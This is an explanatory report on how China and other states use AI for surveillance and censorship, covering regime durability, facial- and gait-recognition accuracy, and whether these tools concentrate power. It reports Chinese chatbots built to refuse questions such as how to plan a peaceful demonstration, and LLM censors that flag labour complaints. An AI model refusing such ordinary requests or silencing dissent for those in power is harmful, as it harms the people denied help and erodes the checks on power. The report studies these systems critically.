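# State surveillance and censorship with AI, and whether they concentrate power

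## What it means for surveillance and censorship to concentrate power

State surveillance is a government's systematic collection of information about people, and state censorship is its control over what they can publish, send and read. Both are far older than computers. Over roughly the past decade, governments have added artificial intelligence (AI) to them, using software that recognises people on video by their face or walk, links camera, phone and travel records to a named person, or reads messages and removes those the authorities do not want passed on. China has gone furthest in this. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

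AI is rarely the whole of a surveillance or censorship system. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe it as one layer in a stack that also includes biometric databases, internet filters, device tracking and payment systems, many of which predate recent machine learning. They argue that AI adds speed, scale and the ability to adjust. Whether these additions move power into fewer hands is a separate question from whether they help authoritarian governments survive, because a tool could do either without the other.

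### Power, regimes and durability

Power becomes concentrated when the ability to make decisions and compel others shifts to fewer people, and fewer others can refuse, remove or correct them. Both parts of this definition matter. A police chief who can locate any resident within an hour has gained an ability, but a judge may still be able to forbid the search, a subordinate to refuse it, and voters to dismiss the government that wanted it. Lists of AI risks often use the term more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes wealth as well as power, and companies as well as states. One expert quoted there imagines three large AI corporations gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance.

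An authoritarian regime is a government that free elections cannot remove and independent courts do not bind. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, home to 74% of the world's population. Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number could be anywhere from 84 to 105. China is in the lowest category, closed autocracy, and is not a borderline case. In 32 of the 44 countries now becoming less democratic, the government is censoring the media more, which makes censorship the most common tactic in those countries.

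Regime durability is how long a regime survives, so measuring it depends on how a regime is defined. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine who can lead and who influences the leaders. By that definition, the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 was one regime under two shahs, and the clerical state that replaced it is another. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long, because roughly half the time the regime survived the leader's removal. Evidence that a technology keeps a leader in office therefore doesn't show that it preserves the regime. More than half of the regime breakdowns led to a new autocracy rather than to democracy.

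The usual measure of durability is a regime's yearly chance of falling. In the same data it was about 13% for regimes that the military ran as an institution and about 2% for monarchies. If the yearly chance *h* stays constant, the share of regimes that survive *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. About a quarter of regimes would therefore survive a decade at 13%, compared with about four-fifths at 2%. A tool that halved the military regimes' risk would raise their ten-year survival from about a quarter to about a half, so cutting the yearly risk by even a few percentage points would matter a good deal to the people living under them.

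### Revolt from below, removal from within

A dictator can lose power to the population or to allies in the regime. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik calls the threat from the population the problem of authoritarian control and the threat from allies the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. The second problem exists because dictators seldom have the resources to govern alone, so they rely on generals, party figures or traditional elites, any of whom may turn on them.

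Colleagues have been the greater danger. Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish the manner of exit for 303 of them. Insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise; assassins and foreign powers account for the rest. (These are leaders, not regimes, and the count leaves out natural deaths and orderly successions.)

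Both dangers involve the army and the police. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd of roughly 100,000 in Bucharest. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was a prisoner. Svolik uses the case to illustrate revolt from below, but the revolt succeeded in large part because soldiers stopped obeying orders.

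A ruler facing either threat needs to know who the opponents are, keep them from coordinating, and have orders carried out. A strike leader and a plotting general must each find allies before the ruler hears of it. But the tools do not work equally well against both, because somebody has to run the cameras and databases, and the head of the security service is an insider too. Geddes and colleagues treat control of the security apparatus as one sign of whether a dictator rules personally or shares power with other officers. A surveillance system could strengthen a regime against its population while leaving the ruler more vulnerable to the person who operates it.

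Power can also be highly concentrated in a regime that doesn't outlast its leader. Svolik describes "established autocrats" such as Stalin and Saddam Hussein, whose allies no longer had a credible way to remove them. Power in such regimes is about as concentrated as it can be, and the leaders tend to stay for a long time. But in the data of Geddes and colleagues, regimes built around one man fail at nearly the same rate as their leaders fall, because succession within them is rare.

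### One strike, several points of intervention

Suppose a worker in a Chinese factory has gone two months without wages and wants to organise a strike. She first asks a chatbot how to do it. China's national standard for generative AI lists 31 categories of "safety" risk, and developers can check their models against it with a companion set of test questions. Ryan and colleagues report that this set classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. The standard requires models to decline questions on such topics at least 95% of the time, so the chatbot probably won't help her.

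She then writes to her workmates, but the message may not arrive. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), describes a user of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality in September 2025. The message stayed on the sender's desktop, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. This is one user's account, though a second user tried the same phrase with the same result. Censorship of this sort makes it harder for people to coordinate, because they do not find out that others are as angry as they are.

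So she arranges to meet a few of them in person. Cameras on the way can turn her face into a face template, a list of numbers that software compares with the templates on a watchlist of people the police want or monitor. If she led a dispute at her last factory, she may already be on it. A police data platform, which links each person's camera, phone, travel and other records, might detect that the same six phones have spent two evenings in the same tea house and alert an officer. If the police visit her that night, they have practised preventive repression, stopping an organiser before any protest forms and without outsiders seeing anything.

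Her workmates may also stay at home because they expect the cameras to identify them and the police to punish them. This deterrence depends as much on what people believe about the system as on how accurate it is. If enough of them turn up anyway, the ruler faces Ceauşescu's problem again, because the police can use cameras to identify people but still need officers willing to detain them.

### Systems that label and systems that write

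Most of the tools in this example use an older kind of machine learning. Ryan and colleagues distinguish the "discriminative" AI that spread during the 2010s, which sorts data into categories and predicts outcomes, from the generative AI that followed. A face matcher is discriminative, and can only take an image and return a likely identity. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text, can read a passage, classify it and write a new one.

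If a worker avoids the word "strike" and instead suggests that everyone on the line "catch a cold" on Monday, a filter that searches for forbidden words will miss the message. An older classifier may catch it if someone trained it on enough similar examples. An LLM can follow an instruction in ordinary language to flag any call for workers to stop work together, even when the wording is new to it. It can also summarise the conversation for an officer or write a reply that plays down the grievance.

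Some evidence suggests that developers in China have worked on automating the reading that censorship requires. TechCrunch's news report *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a leaked database of 133,000 examples for an LLM meant to flag content sensitive to the Chinese government. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the system also targets labour disputes. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at UC Berkeley, as expecting such a model to "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state control over information. The same article notes that the dataset's exact origin has not been established. The dataset is good evidence that someone was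 building such a censor, but weaker evidence of how widely it is used.

### Harm from systems that work as intended

Much AI safety research studies misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Surveillance and censorship can cause harm even when the system does exactly what its owner wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the general argument for AI far more powerful than today's. An aligned system pursues human goals by definition, so if the humans in charge of it have malicious goals, it pursues those. Better engineering does not remove this danger, because a more accurate face matcher is as useful to a secret police as it is to a police force supervised by courts.

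The other half of the argument is that AI could replace people who might refuse to cooperate. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude says that people who seized or entrenched power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and warns that AI could remove that need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators must rely on others today, but would no longer have to if AI that follows their commands performed the key functions of the state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that trained humans are more likely than an automated drone army to object to an unlawful order. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar expects the process to reinforce itself as those in power use their AI advantage to secure their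 position, which is the starting point for fears of permanent totalitarian rule.

These predictions are about AI that has taken over much of the work of government, which goes well beyond cameras and message filters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can shift power even when it behaves as its operators intend, but argues that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. It asks anyone who predicts either outcome to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That is a fair requirement, and much of the evidence on surveillance bears on whether correction would fail.

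The phrase "AI safety" does not settle the matter, because governments mean different things by it. Ryan and colleagues compare four official uses:

- Under President Biden, the United States tied safety to testing, transparency and civil-rights safeguards.
- The European Union's AI Act sets obligations according to risk and puts fundamental rights at the centre.
- The second Trump administration revoked Biden's framework in 2025 and asked for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".
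- In China, safe AI is AI that upholds "core socialist values" and the stability of the state.

The worker's chatbot is unsafe under the Chinese standard if it answers her question, but at fault under a standard based on freedom of expression if it refuses. ASPI attributes the contrast to intent, with harm in democracies coming mostly from neglect and harm in China from design. The Chinese categories are more mixed than that implies. The political group is the largest, but they also cover privacy violations, racism and false information. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), a companion article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, argues that the technology industry's definition of safety also leaves something out. The industry uses the term for systems that reflect human values and protect well-being, without considering abuse by governments. The article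 argues that safety should include protection from such abuse, and warns that democracies could also build systems that centralise power.

### Three positions

Some argue that these tools entrench authoritarian rule. The best-known empirical support is "AI-tocracy", a study of protest and police purchases of facial recognition in China. If they are right, regimes with such tools should face less protest, depend less on their subordinates and fall less often.

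Sceptics answer that the effect is overstated. Carrozza and colleagues point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising while digital control has increased, and that unpaid wages remain a grievance whatever censors delete. Law adds that heavy repression deprives censorship software of the dissenting speech it needs to learn from, which is one reason human reviewers still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases.

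The third position, which Carrozza and colleagues ultimately take, is that the effect depends on the institutions that hold the tools. They see the greatest danger in countries that are still becoming authoritarian, where a government can buy ready-made much of what China took decades to build. On this view, the same camera network could concentrate power in one country and not in another, depending on who can inspect it, challenge it in court or switch it off.

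## How facial recognition picks a person out of a crowd

The power a camera network gives a government depends partly on how often it identifies the right person. The best software is now extremely accurate with good photographs, but less accurate with faces filmed at an angle in a moving crowd. Even a tiny error rate produces many false alerts when a network scans a million faces a day.

### From video frame to alert

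Suppose the factory worker who wants to organise a strike walks past a street camera. The software first has to detect her face, which means finding the part of each video frame that contains it. If she is wearing a mask or looking at the ground, the software may fail, and the police would need another method, such as recognising her gait. If it succeeds, it can follow her from frame to frame and pick out the clearest views of her face.

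Next, the software aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotating and scaling the image so that they sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned image into a list of numbers called a face template. Engineers train this network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers have no simple meaning, such as the width of the nose, and are useful only for comparing templates.

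To compare two templates, *a* and *b*, many systems treat each as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and measure the angle between them. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two templates number by number and adding up the results. ‖*a*‖ is the length of the arrow for *a*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. If templates had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

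The software then reports a match if the score is at or above a threshold. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy, according to *Face Recognition* (2026) by Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 and others' from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the software has the right person.

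Finally, the system returns one or more possible matches, each with a name and any other information the police have attached to the photograph. A person may check the matches before an officer acts.

### Gates, streets and archives

At an airport gate, the software compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport, which is called one-to-one verification. She wants to be recognised, so she looks at the camera, and if the gate rejects her by mistake she can try again or find an official. A street camera runs a one-to-many search. The passer-by has not claimed to be anyone, so the software has to compare her face with every entry on the watchlist and reject all the wrong ones.

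One-to-many search is much harder than one-to-one matching because every comparison can produce a false match. Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face will unlock a phone with Face ID at about one in a million, a figure Grother cites. That is good enough for a phone, but software with the same error rate would produce about 12 false matches per search of a database of 12 million people.

One-to-many searches can be live or retrospective. In a live search, cameras check each passer-by against the watchlist. Officers nearby may have only a minute or two to react, so the system has to keep false matches rare. A retrospective search usually starts with a particular person. Police may take an unknown face from a video of a protest and search for it in a database of identity photographs, or take a known face and search stored footage for every place it appeared last month.

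Police who search after the event have traditionally used no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, and an investigator decides whether any of them is the right person. NIST points out that if the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight are wrong.

Preventive repression in the street requires searching live camera feeds, because the police have to find the organiser before the meeting. Stored footage may be enough to deter people, because the police can still punish someone even if an investigator takes a week to identify a blurred face.

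### Two kinds of error

The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that return a match. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people on the watchlist that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, because it cannot adjust it to the person in the picture.

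False positives also depend on the length of the watchlist. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *m*, and the watchlist has *N* entries, then the chance of at least one false match in a search is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *m* when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one pair in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alerts.

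A government that puts ten times as many people on its watchlist will get about ten times as many false alerts, unless it raises the threshold and accepts more misses. But some newer software adjusts each score based on the rest of the database, or arranges the templates in a network so that it doesn't have to compare every pair. In some of these systems, the false positive rate stays roughly flat as the database grows.

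### A million faces a day

A hypothetical network scans 1,000,000 faces a day, 20 of which belong to people on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an officer who responds to an alert has less than a 2% chance of meeting the right person. False alerts outnumber true ones, even though the software is not especially bad, because almost everyone scanned is absent from the watchlist.

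The operator can improve on this in several ways. The rates in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Change to the system | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Stricter threshold: finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Second camera must agree, with unrelated errors | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Second camera must agree, but repeats half the false matches | 16 | 500 | 3% |
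| Human check keeps 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones | 16 | 100 | 14% |

A second camera helps a lot if glare or a passing shadow caused the first one's mistake. It helps much less if the woman who was flagged really does resemble someone on the watchlist, because the resemblance will still be there at the next camera. For the same reason, false alerts will tend to fall on the same people repeatedly.

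Having staff check 1,018 alerts a day at two minutes each takes about 34 hours of their time. People are also poor at the task. Grother reports that software is now far better than humans at matching unfamiliar faces, especially when the humans are tired, untrained or in a hurry. Humans can still do better with siblings, or by spotting a small feature that rules someone out. Reviewers with other information, such as that the wanted man is already in prison, can also catch errors that comparing faces would not reveal.

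Suppose instead that the police know which street to watch, and the same 20 people are among only 1,000 who walk down it to a meeting. The original system would give 18 true alerts and about one false one. Facial recognition is therefore much more useful to a police force that has other information about where its opponents will be.

### What NIST's tests show for photographs

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation lets developers submit software, which NIST runs on images the developers have not seen. By February 2023 it had evaluated more than 300 one-to-many algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

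The quality of the picture makes a great difference. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of the March 2023 results by a company that took part, gives miss rates at a false positive rate of 0.3%. With frontal police mugshots and a gallery (the database that the software searches) of 12 million, the best algorithm missed 0.12%. The other tests used galleries of 1.6 million:

- For pictures from a cheap webcam, the best miss rate was 0.65%.
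- For border photographs taken at least ten years apart, it was 1.23%.
- At immigration kiosks, where people look down at a screen and the camera sometimes cuts off part of the face, it was 4.77%.
- For faces in profile, it was 5.89%.

The choice of software also matters, especially when the pictures are poor. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65% of the mugshots in the largest gallery but 24.12% of the kiosk pictures, about five times the lowest miss rate for such pictures.

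Later results for good photographs are at least as strong. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't include miss rates.

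Grother has tried the software on himself, adding a portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with later pictures. Algorithms from 2026 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when he searched with a 2014 photograph in which his head is turned 90 degrees from the camera. Nearly all of them still failed on some other pictures, and in one case only one algorithm, a Chinese one, found him, and it ranked him fifteenth. The age of the software also matters. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A police force that bought its system a decade ago and never updated it does not have the accuracy in NIST's latest results.

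### Who gets mistaken for whom

In 2019 NIST published the first study of how errors in one-to-many search differ between demographic groups, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False matches were more common among women, among people from East Asia and Africa, and among the old and the very young. But some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable demographic differences in false matches, according to the study's summary, reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019).

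Six years later, in December 2025, NIST reported that leading algorithms still generally spread their errors unevenly across demographic groups, although some developers had addressed the problem. The size of the gap varies widely between algorithms. In one test, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. At that setting, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, while another's rate for every group was at most about three times its rate for Eastern European women.

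Part of the 200-fold gap exists because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more people to be confused with. Dividing by the size of each group still leaves a gap of about 60-fold. Age can matter just as much. When another algorithm compared photographs of two different people, it falsely matched them about once in 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and once in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

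Better cameras will not remove these differences, because false positives vary between groups even with excellent portraits. One possible cause, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, is that developers trained the software on too few people from a group. Misses depend more on photography, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for someone very tall. They also depend on age. When NIST searched for people whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers, an algorithm from the US company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60.

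These results do not transfer directly to China. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so the high rates for East Asians in many other products are a poor guide to how often Chinese police cameras mismatch Han Chinese faces. NIST sorts people by country of birth, so its figures cannot show whether the same software is less accurate for minorities such as the Uyghurs.

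The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged, because software usually confuses people with others of the same sex and origin. NIST illustrates the effect with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men and an algorithm that confuses two women 100 times as readily as two men. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery produce about 200 false positives, and a thousand such searches for men produce eight. Likewise, if the police fill a watchlist with members of one minority, innocent members of that minority will receive most of the false alerts, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

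### From the laboratory to the street

Grother says a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the reference photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate. The police control few of these conditions on a street. People turn their heads, stand in shadow and walk behind one another, and the only reference photograph may be a years-old snapshot.

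Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. A face that is only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against the wrong person because the software was built for clearer images. Turning the head away from the camera raises both error rates. An operator who tests a system on good portraits and then connects it to distant cameras may therefore get many more false alerts than the test suggested. The threshold can also be wrong because operators often take it from the developer, who may have calibrated it on a different population.

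The best recent evidence on recognizing people who are not posing comes from video. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same recordings of people in several places.

| Setting | People filmed | Gallery size | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 250 | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
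| Public space | 80 | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 50 | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 50 | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| News footage | 500 | 935 | 62% | 20% |

Facial recognition has improved so much that figures from a decade ago badly understate what it can do. In the concourse test, the best software of 2024 missed one person in twenty while making ten false matches in 48 hours of footage. But the tests involved few people, and some of the galleries were tiny. The sports arena result was measured with 200 false matches allowed in about 133 hours and a gallery of only 480.

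The results on news footage may be the best guide to how well software would recognise activists on a watchlist. The people in the footage often faced well away from the camera, and their reference pictures were not taken under controlled conditions either, much like pictures police might collect from social media. The best software missed a fifth of these people. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, software could recognise people at 300 metres even in turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres. The eleven developers that took part did not include the Chinese companies SenseTime and CloudWalk, which led several of NIST's photograph tests in 2023, so the results do not show how well their software handles video.

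Critics have argued that NIST's test photographs are too clean to represent real use. NIST accepts that poor images increase misses, but answers that its tests still reveal uneven false positives, because these appear even in good images. Laboratory figures might understate what the police can do, because a person who crosses a city passes many cameras, and a system that misses her at the first may find her at the fifth. Each extra camera also adds a chance of flagging the wrong person.

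The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, found that the system generated thousands of false positives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes staff confronting customers and searching an 11-year-old girl because of bad matches. False positive rates were higher in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

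### What a mistake costs the police

The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. In policing, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that involved a mistaken match. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, a mistake that a human check should have caught because surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

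Such cases show that courts and regulators often act only after the harm. Still, people who are wrongly arrested can sue, journalists can report their cases, and a judge can ask what evidence the police had besides the match. This gives police a reason to raise the match threshold and accept that they will miss some suspects. The count of nine wrongful arrests also depends on these institutions, since outsiders can count such arrests only where someone can expose them.

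In the example of the million faces, a police force that answers to no independent court could instead keep the low threshold, question all 1,018 people and find the 18 it is looking for. The thousand others would have little means of redress, and some would conclude that the police are watching them. Questioning the factory worker's colleague by mistake on her way home may well deter her from going to the next meeting, but it may also make her angrier with the government.

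Staffing still limits such a force. A thousand false alerts a day occupy officers who could be looking for the people the government wants, and officers who learn that nearly every alert is wrong may stop responding.

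## How gait recognition works and how far China uses it

Gait recognition identifies people on video by their body shape and the way they walk. It can work when a mask hides the face or the person is walking away from the camera, so police could use it where facial recognition fails. Chinese police have shown an interest in it since at least 2018, but most claims about how they use it come from the company that sells the software. Gait recognition is much less accurate in public places than in the laboratory. In a trial at two Chinese railway stations, it recognised only about one passenger in twenty.

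### From a walk to a template

Gait software needs a short video clip, because a single picture does not show how someone moves. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Gait retrieval technical requirements for public video and image*, a draft standard that the city's police proposed, specifies at least two gait cycles, each running from when a heel touches the ground until the same heel touches it again. The clip should also contain at least 15 images of the person, each at least 64 by 128 pixels.

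Gait recognition software first finds the person in each video frame and separates the body from the background to produce a silhouette. The silhouette, usually white on black, keeps the outline of the clothes but loses their colour and pattern. The software then turns the series of silhouettes into a template that it can compare with others, much as face recognition software does.

One early method, from 2004, simply averages the silhouettes. After aligning them, the software calculates a value for each pixel:

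*A*(*x*, *y*) = (*S*₁(*x*, *y*) + *S*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *S*ₙ(*x*, *y*)) / *n*

Here *S*₁(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the body covers pixel (*x*, *y*) in the first frame and 0 otherwise, and the same rule applies to the rest of the *n* frames. In a clip of 30 frames, a pixel in the middle of the chest scores 1, while a pixel that the swinging foot covers in six frames scores 0.2. The average looks like a solid torso with grey blurs where the arms and legs move. It is easy to compute, but it blends postures that might distinguish two people.

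Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Research on GaitSet for Railway Passenger Transportation*, describe a later approach. GaitSet is a neural network that examines each silhouette separately before combining them:

template = *H*(*G*(*F*(*X*)))

*X* is the set of silhouettes. *F* extracts features from each silhouette. *G* combines these features across the set, for example by keeping each feature's highest value. *H* turns the result into a template that brings out the differences between people. Engineers train the network much as they train one for recognizing faces.

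GaitSet produces the same result whatever order the silhouettes come in, so it does not use the sequence of movements. It still does well in laboratory tests, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the shape of the body in each posture rather than the rhythm of the walk.

Researchers now share many of their networks through OpenGait, an open-source project, including DeepGaitV2, a deeper network that recent papers use as a baseline. Other methods replace the silhouette with a skeleton by estimating where the joints are in each frame. A skeleton is less affected by the outline of a coat, but it leaves out much of the body's shape, and the software may put a knee in the wrong place.

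The software then searches a gallery of recorded walks, as face recognition searches a gallery of faces. It can name a person only if the gallery already contains their walk, labelled with their name.

### What else is in the outline

A silhouette reflects both lasting features, such as height and leg length, and things a person can quickly change. A long coat hides the thighs, a rucksack changes the shape of the back, and high heels alter the stride. The same person's silhouette also looks very different when the camera films from the front rather than the side.

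Faking a limp may be a less effective way to evade gait recognition than changing clothes. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*, the company's chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, says that a false limp will not defeat its software because it analyses the whole body, but concedes that covering the legs would lower the score. This is a vendor's claim, but it fits the way GaitSet works, since software that relies heavily on build is affected less by a change of walk than by anything that disguises build.

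In the dark, the software cannot cut out a clean silhouette. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that no silhouette method it compared exceeded 27.3% accuracy in low light.

### Following someone without naming them

Re-identification is a related technique that follows a person from one camera to the next without establishing who they are. It relies on visible features such as clothes, hair and build. If a woman in a red jacket leaves one camera's view and a similar figure enters another's two minutes later, the software can link the two sightings. It may lose her if she takes the jacket off, or confuse her with someone dressed like her.

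Gait recognition avoids some of these mistakes because it ignores colour and texture. But Li, Yan and colleagues point out that it has fewer features to work with, that two people may walk alike, and that a person's outline changes a good deal with their clothes.

Police can combine gait and face recognition. An annex to the Beijing draft describes how to trace a person from a known time and place. The software searches footage from nearby cameras, adds good clips of the target to its samples, and repeats the search around each new place the target appears. It then searches the whole camera network and arranges the sightings into a route. The gait database also holds face and body features, so police could identify the person from one clear view of the face anywhere along the route.

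Mistakes can accumulate in such a search. If the software adds a clip of the wrong person, it will then look for that person too. Even if each added clip had a 90% chance of being right, five in a row would all be right only about 59% of the time.

### Why laboratory results mislead

Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the software's top match is the right person. The oldest dataset still in wide use is CASIA-B, with 124 people filmed from 11 angles as they walked normally, carried a bag or wore a coat. Researchers commonly train the software on 74 of them and test it on the other 50, according to *Beyond Motion Pattern* (2025). In the test, the software therefore chooses among only 50 people, and a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

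Newer datasets are harder. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) describes Gait3D, recorded by 39 cameras in a supermarket, and GREW, which has 26,345 people and 882 cameras. CCPG focuses on clothing changes. SUSTech1K, filmed outdoors, includes clothing changes and night footage. The table gives some of the strongest results of 2025 and 2026.

| Dataset | Conditions | People in dataset | Rank-1 accuracy |
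|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | Laboratory, normal walking | 124 | 97.2% |
| CCPG | Changes of clothing | 200 | 84.8% |
| GREW | Uncontrolled video | 26,345 | 81.7% |
| Gait3D | Supermarket | 4,000 | 78.3% |
| SUSTech1K | Outdoors, changed clothing | 1,050 | 64.8% |

These results come from different methods. *MHRGait* (2026), which uses a model of the body's joints, achieved the CASIA-B figure but scored only 68.2% on CCPG. The CCPG and Gait3D figures come from the diffusion-model paper, which uses silhouettes alone. The GREW result comes from *GaitSnippet* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the SUSTech1K result comes from *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026). A system that also uses colour video scored 88.6% on CCPG, but colour lets a network use hair and skin as well as gait.

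The gap is clearer when one method is tested on several datasets. Li, Yan and colleagues' improved version of GaitSet scored 95.8% on CASIA-B but only 48.2% on GREW. GREW includes far more people who could be mistaken for one another, and its cameras filmed them at awkward angles and partly hidden by obstacles.

DeepGaitV2 reaches 77.7% on GREW, so newer networks have closed much of the gap. Progress since then looks slower. Hou and colleagues published their 81.7% result in August 2025, and *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 81.0% with a different method.

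Even in the harder tests, everyone the software searches for is in the gallery. Police also need to know how many passers-by would set off a false alert, which the usual gait benchmarks, unlike NIST's tests of facial recognition, therefore don't measure.

### What Watrix said it had sold

Huang, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, co-founded Watrix in 2016. In October 2018 the company launched a portable machine of about 15 kilograms. According to the Global Times' *Beijing firm unveils gait recognition tech* (2018), an officer would load video onto it, supply an example clip of the target, and wait about ten minutes for it to search an hour of footage. Watrix said the machine was about 94% accurate and worked at up to 50 metres.

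The machine could not search live video. It could search six hours of recorded footage per hour, so one machine running day and night could just about keep up with six cameras. That might be fast enough to help detectives trace a robber's escape, but not to monitor a whole city.

Huang said the company had signed deals with police in Shanghai and in Beijing's Fengtai district, and that security officials in Xinjiang were interested. Watrix also said that police had tried the product for more than 1,000 hours and used it in more than 20 cases. It reported deals worth more than 132 million yuan (about $19 million) with partners in 12 provinces and municipalities. The Taipei Times reported in 2018 that police were already using gait recognition on the streets of Beijing and Shanghai. In the same report, Huang admitted that the software was not as good as facial recognition but called it good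 enough for commercial use.

In 2019 Watrix announced a second version, which it said could analyse live video from a very large city. Huang told the South China Morning Post that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had run trials and that laboratory accuracy now exceeded 96%. He said China had about 300,000 wanted criminals, but the company's database covered only those whose gait had already been recorded.

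None of these reports includes an independent test, the size of the gallery or the number of wrong matches. An accuracy of 94% or 96% would be unremarkable on CASIA-B but extraordinary on GREW. Seven years after the launch, *GaitSnippet*, which Huang co-wrote, reached 81.7% on GREW, well below the accuracy his company advertised in 2018.

### Standards, databases and police research

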